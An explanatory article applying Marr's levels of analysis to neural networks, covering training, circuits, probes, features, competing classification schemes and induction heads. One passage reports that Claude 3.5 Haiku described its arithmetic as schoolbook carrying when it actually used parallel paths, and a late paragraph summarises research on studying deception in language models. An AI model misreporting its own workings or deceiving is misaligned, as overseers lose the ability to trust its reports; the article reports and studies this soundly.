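# Marr's levels of analysis applied to neural networks: what is computed, by which algorithm, and in what substrate

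## What are Marr's three levels, and what is there to explain in a neural network?

Marr's levels of analysis are three questions about any system that processes information, such as a brain, a pocket calculator or a computer program: what the system computes and why, how it does so, and what physical parts do it. They are named after David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cognitive scientists have long used the levels to sort explanations of the mind, and some researchers now apply them to artificial neural networks, the systems behind most current AI.

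The idea grew out of Marr's disappointment with his own 1969 theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. The theory held that each of the cerebellum's main cells could learn more than 200 patterns. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) complained that even if the theory was right, it didn't help anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm. Recordings from single neurons had the same defect. Finding a cell that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view would show that such a cell exists, but not what it is for or how the brain builds it out of simpler cells.

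Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, proposed four "nearly independent" levels of description for the nervous system: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms and the hardware. A companion paper from the same year, Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gives adders and memories as examples of mechanisms, and transistors and neurons as examples of hardware. The 1982 version, which became the standard one, has no separate level for mechanisms. Its three levels are:

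- **The computational level.** What is the goal of the computation, why does it suit the task, and what is the logic of the strategy?
- **The algorithmic level.** Which representations does the system use for its input and output, and which algorithm turns one into the other?
- **The implementational level.** How do physical parts realise the representations and the algorithm?

### The cash register

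Marr illustrates the levels with the cash register at a supermarket checkout. At the computational level, the register adds. Addition maps a pair of numbers to a single number. The order and grouping of the numbers don't affect the result, adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged, and every number has an inverse (−4 for 4) that gives zero when added to it. These properties hold however the numbers are written.

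Explaining why the register adds rather than multiplies takes a separate argument, based on what we expect when shopping. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing. The bill should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. A customer who buys an item and returns it should have spent nothing overall. These expectations match the properties of addition one for one, and Marr concluded that they define addition.

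Strictly, the four rules don't quite single out addition. A shop that charged the cube root of the sum of the cubed prices would obey all four, and would sell a $3 item and a $4 item together for about $4.50. For prices in whole cents, addition is the only function that also satisfies a fifth rule, that any number of one-cent items costs that number of cents. With this rule added, the argument still starts from what the task requires and derives the function that meets the requirement.

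Commentators have often dropped the "why" and treated the computational level as a bare statement of the function. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, object that this leaves out how the function relates to the device's surroundings. Their example is a network of neurons in the brainstem that receives signals about how fast the eye is moving and sends out signals about where the eye should be. The network integrates velocity, or adds it up over time, because a real eye's position is related to its velocity in that way, and a network that multiplied its inputs would leave the eye pointing in the wrong direction.

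To explain how the register adds, we need a representation, which Marr defined as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does this. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Arabic numerals show whether a number is a power of ten, binary shows whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult.

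The choice of representation then influences which algorithm is used. To add 36 and 59 in Arabic numerals, the schoolbook procedure adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, for a total of 95. In binary the same sum is 100100 + 111011 = 1011111, and the carry happens in a different place. Another algorithm for Arabic numerals is to count up from 36 in fifty-nine steps, which is slow but requires only knowing which number comes next. All three procedures compute the same function, addition.

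The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. An electronic cash register and a child with a pencil may both add from right to left and carry, but the register uses wires and transistors, while the child uses neurons and a hand. An older register uses gears. Marr also mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that runs a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

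So several algorithms can compute the same function, and several kinds of machine can run the same algorithm. But these choices affect one another. Marr used the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory will compute it with one algorithm, and an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will use a quite different one. Still, Marr held that the levels are "coupled, but only loosely", a claim that others have since disputed.

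When two algorithms compute the same function, researchers can often tell which one a brain uses from the mistakes it makes. Algorithms that agree under good conditions tend to fail in different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information. For example, Marr and Poggio proposed two algorithms, one after the other, for matching the images from the left and right eyes. According to Marr, the evidence that ruled out the first and supported the second came mainly from experiments on human perception, while the computational theory stayed the same.

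### The parts of a neural network

In AI, a neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called *neurons*, which only loosely resemble biological neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. With this function, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 1 has an activation of 6 − 1 = 5. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training.

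Nobody types in the weights. In deep learning, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, training on examples takes the place of hand-written instructions. The weights usually start as random numbers. The developers choose a *training objective*, a score for how well the network does, and an error *L* that falls as the score improves. For each weight *w*, calculus gives the slope ∂*L*/∂*w*, the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases. *Gradient descent* then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

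*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. The procedure does this for all the weights at once and repeats it over an enormous number of examples.

A language model's main training objective is *next-token prediction*. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. The error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 for 0.9. Training on this objective is called *pre-training*. In *post-training*, developers adjust the weights further towards other objectives, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a checker can confirm as correct.

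Most leading models are *transformers*, which have two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, so the network can use an earlier word when it predicts a later one. Multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position separately.

In *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, a *feature* is a property of the input or context that a network encodes. In an image network, for example, early layers may encode edges, and later layers faces. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a network has to encode more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore often look for features in *directions* in the space of activations rather than in single neurons. A direction is a particular pattern across many neurons, such as one rising while another falls.

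A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that produces, or that researchers say produces, a given behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe an unusually clean one in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero; in the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron becomes active at an opening mark of either kind, while another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later, an attention layer uses the first neuron's activity to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to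 the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

To check the circuit, Gao and colleagues froze every activation outside it at its average value, and the network still did the task. When they froze the circuit instead and left the rest alone, performance collapsed. Changing activations and observing the effect is called an *intervention*, and it gives better evidence than a correlation between a neuron and a word.

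An intervention can also swap one piece of content for another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. The model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and the researchers found that features for Texas were active along the way. When they suppressed these and switched on the features for California, which they had located with a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore goes through an intermediate step about the state, although the researchers also saw signs of a parallel shortcut.

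### An algorithm that nobody wrote

In a conventional program, someone chose the algorithm. A designer decided that the cash register should hold decimal digits and carry from right to left, so an engineer who has lost the manual can at least assume that there was a design to recover. In a trained network, people chose only the objective, the architecture (how many layers, of what kind, with what connections) and the data. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to these systems and points out that we know more about the training objective, which humans wrote down explicitly, than about the representations and algorithms, which came out of training. OpenAI likewise writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that its researchers design the rules of training and the particular behaviours emerge.

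Anyone who holds a neural network's weights can print every one of them, record every activation and run the same input a thousand times with one number changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But a list of billions of weights does not include a description of the steps the network carries out. Marr remarked that someone who recorded from single elements of an ordinary computer would be unlikely to discern what any of them was doing.

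A neural network's output reveals little about the algorithm that produced it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) lists two explanations one might have guessed, that the model had memorised a huge table of sums or that it had learned the longhand method taught in school. Either would produce 95. Lindsey and colleagues instead found two paths running in parallel. One estimates the total as somewhere near 92. The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to retrieve the fact that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95 without any carrying.

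Asking the model does not reveal its algorithm either. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between this explanation and the model's actual method to how it learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and to do them by whatever method gradient descent found.

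Another of the circuits that Gao and colleagues traced suggests that the difference matters even when the answers are right. The task was to close a list in Python with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. A programmer would probably keep a count, adding one at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. The network instead averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and tests whether the average is high enough. The two methods agree on short lists, but the extra tokens in a long list dilute the average. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would get long nested lists wrong, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability, without the forced zeros, made the same mistake.

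Results this clear are still the exception. The bracket circuit comes from a small network built to be easy to interpret, and its makers chose that circuit because it seemed simple. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not built to be easy to interpret. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

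## Which level do weights, activations, features and behaviour belong to?

The quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues traced could describe either the network's algorithm or the parts that carry it out. Researchers who have applied Marr's levels to neural networks disagree about which. One scheme puts circuits at the algorithmic level, two others put them at the implementational level, and a fourth reserves the implementational level for computer hardware. The schemes conflict partly because researchers mean different things by "the system", and partly because the schemes classify research methods instead of the questions that Marr classified.

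### The learner and the trained network

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) wrote *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* to give a common vocabulary to researchers who kept misunderstanding one another. One of their examples is DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen images. At the computational level, DQN's goal is to choose actions that maximise reward, and at the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning.

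Q-learning is built around a quantity *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward the program can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards. The correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The number γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is an average over possible outcomes. The program starts with poor estimates and improves them as it plays. Suppose its estimate for moving left is 10. It moves left, earns 1 point, and its estimate for the best next move is 12. With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so the program raises its estimate from 10 towards 11.8. Another algorithm, SARSA, replaces the maximum with the estimate for the move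 the program actually makes next, which may not be the best one.

Hamrick and Mohamed place the software that does all this at the implementational level. It includes the architecture of the neural network that produces the estimates, the procedure that adjusts its weights, and a store of past experience that the program replays during training. But when they analyse DQN's visual network on its own, its architecture moves up to the algorithmic level. The network's goal is to turn an image into a compact representation that doesn't depend on where things are in the image. Its algorithm is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, and its implementation is the choice of processors. Hamrick and Mohamed see no contradiction, since any component can be analysed as a system in its own right. They call disagreement with their classifications "a desired outcome",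 because it forces people to state their assumptions.

Neither analysis covers what the network learned. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object that such examples may help with design decisions but have no bearing on what a trained network represents or which algorithm it carries out. For example, critics had complained that DQN doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is when it plays Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. Hamrick and Mohamed split the complaint in two. It might concern the goal, because a reward for points does not require the program to discover objects, or it might concern the choice of a convolutional network, whose representations may suit objects poorly. Someone could settle both questions and still not know whether a particular trained copy of DQN has a feature for the paddle. Finding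 out would require examining its activations.

Q-learning changes the weights during training. When training ends, the weights are fixed and Q-learning stops. The program then turns the image on the screen into an estimate for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. How it computes the estimates from the image is a separate question. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, warns against confusing the program a trained system executes with the learning algorithm that produced it.

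Both the learner and the trained network are systems that process information, and Marr's questions apply to both. But "the algorithm" of a language model can then mean gradient descent, or it can mean something like the averaging of bracket signals that Gao and colleagues found. The first is in every textbook, while the second took an investigation. (Hamrick and Mohamed mention a proposal by Marr's collaborator Tomaso Poggio to make learning a level of its own.)

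### Four ways to sort the methods

Davies and Khakzar apply the levels to the trained network. They divide interpretability into *semantic interpretation*, the study of what a network represents, and *algorithmic interpretation*, the study of what operations it performs on those representations. Both belong to Marr's algorithmic level.

Semantic interpretation includes *probes* and *sparse autoencoders*. Probes are small classifiers trained on labelled examples to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers then work out what each direction stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Davies and Khakzar give the example of a feature for the Golden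 Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in a large language model. It responded to text about the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. Researchers can also change activations to alter a model's behaviour, which is called *steering*. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened the bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge in answer to many questions where it normally would not.

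Circuits belong to algorithmic interpretation, because a circuit describes operations. Explanations that relate outputs to inputs without describing anything in between fall outside both categories. Davies and Khakzar compare them to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied stimulus and response and ignored mental processes.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) sort the tools of both neuroscience and interpretability by Marr's levels. They put behavioural experiments at the computational level, and probes, sparse autoencoders and steering at the algorithmic level. They put circuits and studies of what single neurons respond to at the implementational level, along with *ablation*, which switches a component off, and *activation patching*, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

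Ku and colleagues pair the computational level with computational modelling, the algorithmic level with cognitive psychology, and the implementational level with neuroscience. They place behavioural experiments mainly at the algorithmic level, because cognitive psychologists infer mental processes from behaviour. They place almost all methods for looking inside the network, including sparse autoencoders, at the implementational level, because neuroscientists record from cells and stimulate them.

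Zednik, a philosopher who was writing about explainable AI before several of these methods existed, breaks Marr's levels into four questions. The computational level covers *what* a system does and *why*, the algorithmic level covers *how*, and the implementational level covers *where*, by which Zednik means the physical hardware.

| | Davies and Khakzar | He and colleagues | Ku and colleagues | Zednik |
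|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Algorithmic (representations) | Algorithmic; implementational when used to locate a function | Implementational, as analysis of what activations encode | Algorithmic |
| Features | Algorithmic (representations) | Algorithmic if found with sparse autoencoders; implementational if found by studying single neurons | Implementational | Algorithmic; also implementational if tied to particular hardware |
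| Circuits | Algorithmic (operations) | Implementational | Implementational | Not covered |
| Steering | Algorithmic (representations) | Algorithmic | Implementational | Algorithmic |
| Behavioural tests | Outside both categories | Computational | Mainly algorithmic; computational when compared with an ideal | Computational, as descriptions of inputs and outputs |

All four columns describe trained networks, so the difference between learner and trained network does not explain why they differ. Both He and colleagues and Ku and colleagues borrow from neuroscience and cognitive science and consider language models, but they agree on little in the table besides circuits.

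### Are weights part of the hardware?

Much of the disagreement over features and circuits depends on what counts as the substrate. Ku and colleagues treat artificial neurons and their weighted connections as the counterpart of cells in a brain, so they count a finding about them as a finding about implementation. For Zednik, the substrate is the machine. His "where" questions, which a complete wiring diagram of the network could not answer, include which chips a self-driving car uses for vision, where investigators should look for data after a fatal accident, and in which country a company stores its customers' records.

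A weight is a number, not a physical part like a gear, and the same file of weights can run on different makes of chip. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) place both the multiplications that involve the weights and the way hardware carries them out at the implementational level. He et al. suspect that the line between algorithm and implementation is weaker in artificial networks than in brains, because biology offers many possible ways to implement an algorithm, whereas artificial neurons are much simpler. Ku et al. also say that neural networks blur this line.

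Marr asked how physical parts implement the representations and the algorithm, so the level a part belongs to depends on how we state the algorithm. Suppose we say that the quotation-mark circuit finds the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the text. Neurons, an attention layer and some weights implement those steps, and chips implement the neurons and weights. If we instead state the steps as multiplications and additions, the weights are part of the algorithm, and only the chips are implementation.

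Gao and colleagues reported both the circuit's steps and the parts that carry them out. Davies and Khakzar's scheme labels the circuit by its steps and Ku and colleagues' by its parts, so the labels conflict even though both groups could agree on every fact about the circuit.

### An explanation that is always available

The full record of a network's calculation from input to output is an explanation of the output that nobody has to discover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the *straightforward explanation*. For a network *f* that gives output *y* on input *x*, it is the trace of *f*(*x*), which amounts to a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*.

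The trace describes a single neuron's activation exactly, in one line of arithmetic. It is just as accurate for a language model with 8 billion weights, where it contains roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that such explanations are typically not good, because they are neither concise nor illuminating. They want an explanation to compress what it explains by finding regularities that also hold for new cases. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 proves that the model outputs 95, but we can't learn anything directly about 36 plus 58 from its multiplications. Lindsey and colleagues' account, with one path for the approximate total and another for the last digit, covers many sums and suggests what kinds of error to look for.

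Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the trace at the implementational level. Davies and Khakzar describe almost the same thing as a trivial answer at the algorithmic level. They write that without interpretation, one can only point to the activations as the representations and to the whole calculation as the algorithm. Both descriptions are defensible, because the trace is a list of steps that computes the output. But Marr's algorithmic level also covers what the representations are, and a trace contains only numbers. It might show that an activation is 4.7 without showing that 4.7 stands for a double quotation mark. Finding that out requires comparing many inputs or intervening.

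### What does a network compute?

The computational level raises a different problem. The function a neural network's designers aimed at, the function it computes and the function its users need can differ, whereas for a cash register all three are addition.

Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. The photographs showed the friendly tanks in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network learned to sort them by the weather. What it computed depends on which description we use. Its training objective was to give the correct labels for the training photographs, and a cloud detector meets that objective perfectly. Its actual function from inputs to outputs was closer to "cloudy or not", so it would label an enemy tank on a sunny day as friendly. The goal its owners ascribed to it was to recognise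 enemy tanks, and it failed to do that.

Ku and colleagues start from the training objective, which is the easiest of the three levels to state. But the objective measures performance only on the training data, and two networks with equally good scores can treat a new input differently. He and colleagues add that the abilities of large models go well beyond predicting the next word. They compare this with evolution. Even if we say that a brain's only objective is to help produce offspring, we still speak of memory and navigation as separate abilities with their own problems to solve.

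Answering Zednik's "what" question means describing the function a network actually computes, and nobody can write that function out for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. Behavioural tests sample this function, and any short description of it is a generalisation from the sample. Describing the function also doesn't answer Marr's "why" question. Zednik says that this requires showing that the function tracks some regularity in the network's surroundings, such as the relationship between a loan applicant's circumstances and the risk of default. A bank employee who sees an output of 0.794 needs to know that it means high risk, and a regulator needs to know whether the system produced it by treating a foreign place of birth as a warning sign.

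Researchers also ascribe goals when they compare a model with an ideal. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, the total is 0.1 too high. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's probability judgements depart from such rules systematically, much as people's do, and they treat this as a computational-level result. But next-token prediction does not require coherent probability judgements about the weather, so the standard comes from the researchers.

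The choice between these readings can change whether two systems count as alike. He and colleagues give the example of image networks that recognise objects more by texture than by shape. Shown a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, such a network tends to classify it by the skin, whereas people rely more on the outline. We can describe the network and the human visual system as sharing the goal of recognising objects but using different algorithms. We can also describe the network's goal as recognising objects by texture, in which case the two systems differ at the computational level. He and colleagues think researchers may be justified in using either description. But if the computational level means the actual function, only the second description is accurate, because the two systems give different answers to the same picture, and the first depends on a goal that we ascribe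 to both.

### Methods and claims

A method can support a claim at a level other than the one where a table puts it. Behavioural tests are the clearest case, because they can support claims about representations and processes from outputs alone. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which vision-language models, which take images as well as text, searched pictures for a target. The models did well when the target was distinctive. When only a combination of features marked it out, such as being both red and square, they did worse as the number of other objects grew. They also mixed up features when describing scenes, much as a person who has seen a red square and a blue circle may remember a red circle. From these results, Ku and colleagues infer that the models process the objects in parallel, using representations of colour and shape that the objects share and that therefore interfere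 with one another.

This kind of inference is common. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, survey more than 250 studies that treat language models as black boxes, and say such studies aim to infer how the models process and generate text. Different processes can lead to the same mistakes, so the inference is indirect, but Marr himself used errors to choose between algorithms.

Conversely, methods that examine a network's internals can support claims about what it computes. Layer-wise relevance propagation scores how much each pixel of an image contributed to a network's output by working back from that output through the activations and weights of every layer. Zednik nonetheless assigns the resulting heatmaps to the computational level, because they can show which feature of the world the network responds to. A heatmap for the tank network, for example, would probably have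 highlighted the clouds.

Probes need more care because researchers often use them to support stronger claims than the evidence allows. Zednik discusses an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues on networks that read sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network might wait for each bracket to close before working out its value, or it might keep a running total and flip the signs where needed. After the network reads the 3, the intermediate result would be 2 − 3 = −1 under the first strategy and 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 under the second. Hupkes and colleagues trained probes to read the intermediate results from the activations, and the readings fitted the running total better.

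A successful probe is evidence about an algorithm, but it shows only what someone can predict from the activations, not that the network uses the information, as Davies and Khakzar stress. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that if researchers insert activations that carry the property into a run on an input that lacks it, the network becomes more likely to treat the input as having it. A successful probe shows only that the first condition is met. Testing the other two requires interventions, which Ku et al. and He et al. class as implementational methods even when the question is what the network represents.

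He and colleagues suggest that researchers state which level each study's main claim belongs to. Their example shows why labels for methods are too crude, since a single research project could establish claims at all three levels. Suppose a language model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. The claim that it can complete sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural and then chooses the matching verb is algorithmic. The claim that a particular set of neurons encodes the number of the subject is implementational.

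Interpretability findings do not all belong to one level, and most of the things they describe can belong to more than one. A pattern of activations is part of the implementation when we ask where the network holds some information, and part of the algorithm when we ask what the pattern represents. A feature belongs to the algorithmic level, while the neurons that carry it belong to the implementational level. Weights implement an algorithm described in terms of features, but they are part of an algorithm described as arithmetic. A computational description has to fit the network's behaviour, which is also evidence about the algorithm and implementation.

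A 2024 paper by He et al. applies Marr's levels to deception. At the implementational level, they would look for circuits that become active when a model deceives, or that help to cause the deception. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and whether it uses one algorithm for all its deceptions or several. At the computational level, they would ask what lying means for an AI system and how the inputs on which the model lies differ from those on which it answers truthfully. They found that most of the relevant research at the time was about implementation and that the computational questions had received the least attention. Without answers to those questions, researchers can't tell whether a circuit that becomes active when a model writes something false is a circuit for deception or is just involved in making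 mistakes.

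## Is a level of analysis the same as a scale of description?

Marr's levels are questions about what a system computes, by which algorithm and in what substrate, and we can ask all three about a part of any size. A common misreading sorts a network's parts by size, placing neurons at the implementational level, circuits at the algorithmic level and the whole model at the computational level.

A small group of transistors in an electronic cash register, for example, adds two digits and a carry. We can ask what the group computes, why the register needs that computation, which steps the group follows and which parts carry them out. The whole register also has an implementational description, which would cover its wiring and power supply.

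In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) come close to equating levels of analysis with scales of description. They write that the computational level studies a system "as a whole", and they use two examples about birds to argue for starting there. The first, from Marr, is that to understand flight we should study aerodynamics before feathers. The second is that we should study flocking in groups, because no single bird would reveal a rule such as "steer to the average heading of your neighbors". Marr's example is about the problem that wings solve, which is the same for one bird or a thousand, while the flocking example is about the size of the system being studied. The steering rule is also a step that each bird carries out, so it belongs to the algorithmic level, even though researchers have to watch the group to find it.

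### Three orderings

Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish Marr's levels of analysis from *levels of organisation*, in which a whole is at a higher level than its parts. A brain is above its neurons, and a neuron is above the ion channels in its membrane. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as mechanisms nested within mechanisms. An account of a brain circuit may treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event, but a smaller mechanism of channels that open and close produces that firing.

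Marr's levels do not nest in this way. Bechtel and Shagrir describe them as three perspectives on one mechanism. The computational perspective concerns the mechanism's surroundings, the algorithmic perspective concerns how its parts are organised, and the implementational perspective concerns what the parts are and what each one does. In their example, all three apply to the same network, which turns eye velocity into eye position.

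Descriptions also differ in *abstraction*, or how much detail they leave out. Bechtel and Shagrir give the example of two components that inhibit each other. Over a wide range of conditions, such a pair acts as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input falls much lower. Biologists often find this arrangement in gene regulatory networks, but the description fits any two components that inhibit each other. It leaves out what the components are made of, but it covers neither anything larger than the pair nor the purpose of the switch.

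*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) calls these three orderings "orthogonal", meaning that a description's place in one does not fix its place in the others. For instance, researchers can describe the implementation of a language model in terms of neurons, circuits or whole modules, and Vilas and colleagues complain that researchers often choose among these out of habit.

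Their own framework has four levels. Between the algorithm and the implementation they put *primitives*, the basic operations and representations from which the algorithm is built, much as Marr and Poggio had a separate level for mechanisms in 1976. Their running example is how a language model recalls facts:

- **Computational problem.** Given a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", return the missing item, Paris.
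- **Algorithm.** One candidate raises the scores of words associated with France, with capitals and with the two together, then combines the scores and picks the highest.
- **Primitives.** A candidate is a memory made of paired vectors. One vector in each pair detects a pattern in the input, and the other supplies the information that goes with it.
- **Implementation.** Multi-layer perceptrons or attention layers could hold these pairs.

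The orderings are not completely independent in practice. As Vilas and colleagues point out, the primitives that researchers expect to find affect how they divide up the network, and the parts they find affect which primitives are plausible.

### One mechanism at three grains

An attention layer contains several *attention heads* that work in parallel. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from the tokens with the largest weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, following the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If a text contains the name "Ada Quill" and later "Ada" again, an induction head makes "Quill" more likely as the next word.

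To identify these heads, Olsson and colleagues gave models random tokens followed by the same tokens again. Ordinary knowledge of which words go together is no help here, so a head that predicts the second copy must be using the first. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give the usual score for a sequence of *s* random tokens and its repeat:

score = (1 / (*s* − 1)) Σ *A*(*s* + *i*, *i* + 1), summed from *i* = 1 to *s* − 1

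Here *A*(*m*, *n*) is the share of attention the head gives to position *n* when the model is at position *m*. With 25 tokens, position 26 holds the same token as position 1, so a perfect induction head at position 26 would put all its attention on position 2 and have a score of 1.

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, which labels each position with the token before it. In the example, this *previous-token head* labels "Quill" with "Ada". When the second "Ada" arrives, the induction head finds the position labelled "Ada" and copies the word there, "Quill". Marr's questions have different answers for the single head, for the pair and for the whole model:

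| | What does it compute, and why? | Which representations and steps? | Which parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Finds the label that matches the current token and promotes the token there; the pair needs this step | Compares the current token with each label, turns the matches into weights, copies | The head's own weights |
| Two-head circuit | After A B … A, promotes B; pairs of tokens often recur in text | Labels each position with the previous token, finds the matching label, copies | Two heads in different layers, and the weights that connect them |
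| Whole model, when it copies | Continues a passage that has appeared before; this improves its predictions | Combines the output of many copying heads with other evidence about the next token | All the heads and other components involved |

Every row, including those for a single head and for the whole model, has both a computational answer and an implementational one.

The comparison in the top row is simple arithmetic. The head computes a vector called a *query* from the current token and a vector called a *key* from each label. It multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the products to get a match score. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight on position *j* is

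*e*^(score *j*) / Σ *e*^(score *k*), summed over all positions *k*

If the matching position has a score of 5 and the other nine have scores of 0, the matching position gets 148 / (148 + 9), or about 94%, of the attention.

Steps other than those in the middle row would also work. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different method in GPT-2, an older language model. In this method, the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions. The induction head adds one to each position and attends to the token there. Both methods use two heads to predict "Quill" after "Ada Quill … Ada".

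Even a list of a whole model's parts can be surprising. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained a model that grew from four layers to 36 by duplicating some of its layers. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

A description can become more abstract without changing its grain or the question it answers. "Find an earlier match and reuse what followed it" still describes steps that attention heads carry out, but it covers more than copying tokens. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes models given sums whose answers are all one too high. Some heads pass on the function "add 1" roughly as induction heads pass on a token, and each contributes a different piece of the function.

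### What do induction heads explain?

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning* in large models, in which a model uses information in its prompt to make better predictions without changing its weights. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Across 34 transformers, this improvement appeared early in training, at about the same time as the induction heads. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

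In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". Copying can't produce this answer, because "Cairo" doesn't appear in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which pass on a compact encoding of the task. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, then replaced a head's activation with its average from prompts with correct examples. If the right answer became more likely, the head was carrying information about the task. They then removed heads of each type from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured how much performance dropped.

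Some heads score fairly high as both induction heads and function-vector heads, which had made induction heads look more important than they were. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot learning about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. But in all except the smaller models, induction heads had more effect than function-vector heads on how much predictions improved between the 50th and 500th tokens. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues came from using "in-context learning" to mean both few-shot learning and this improvement.

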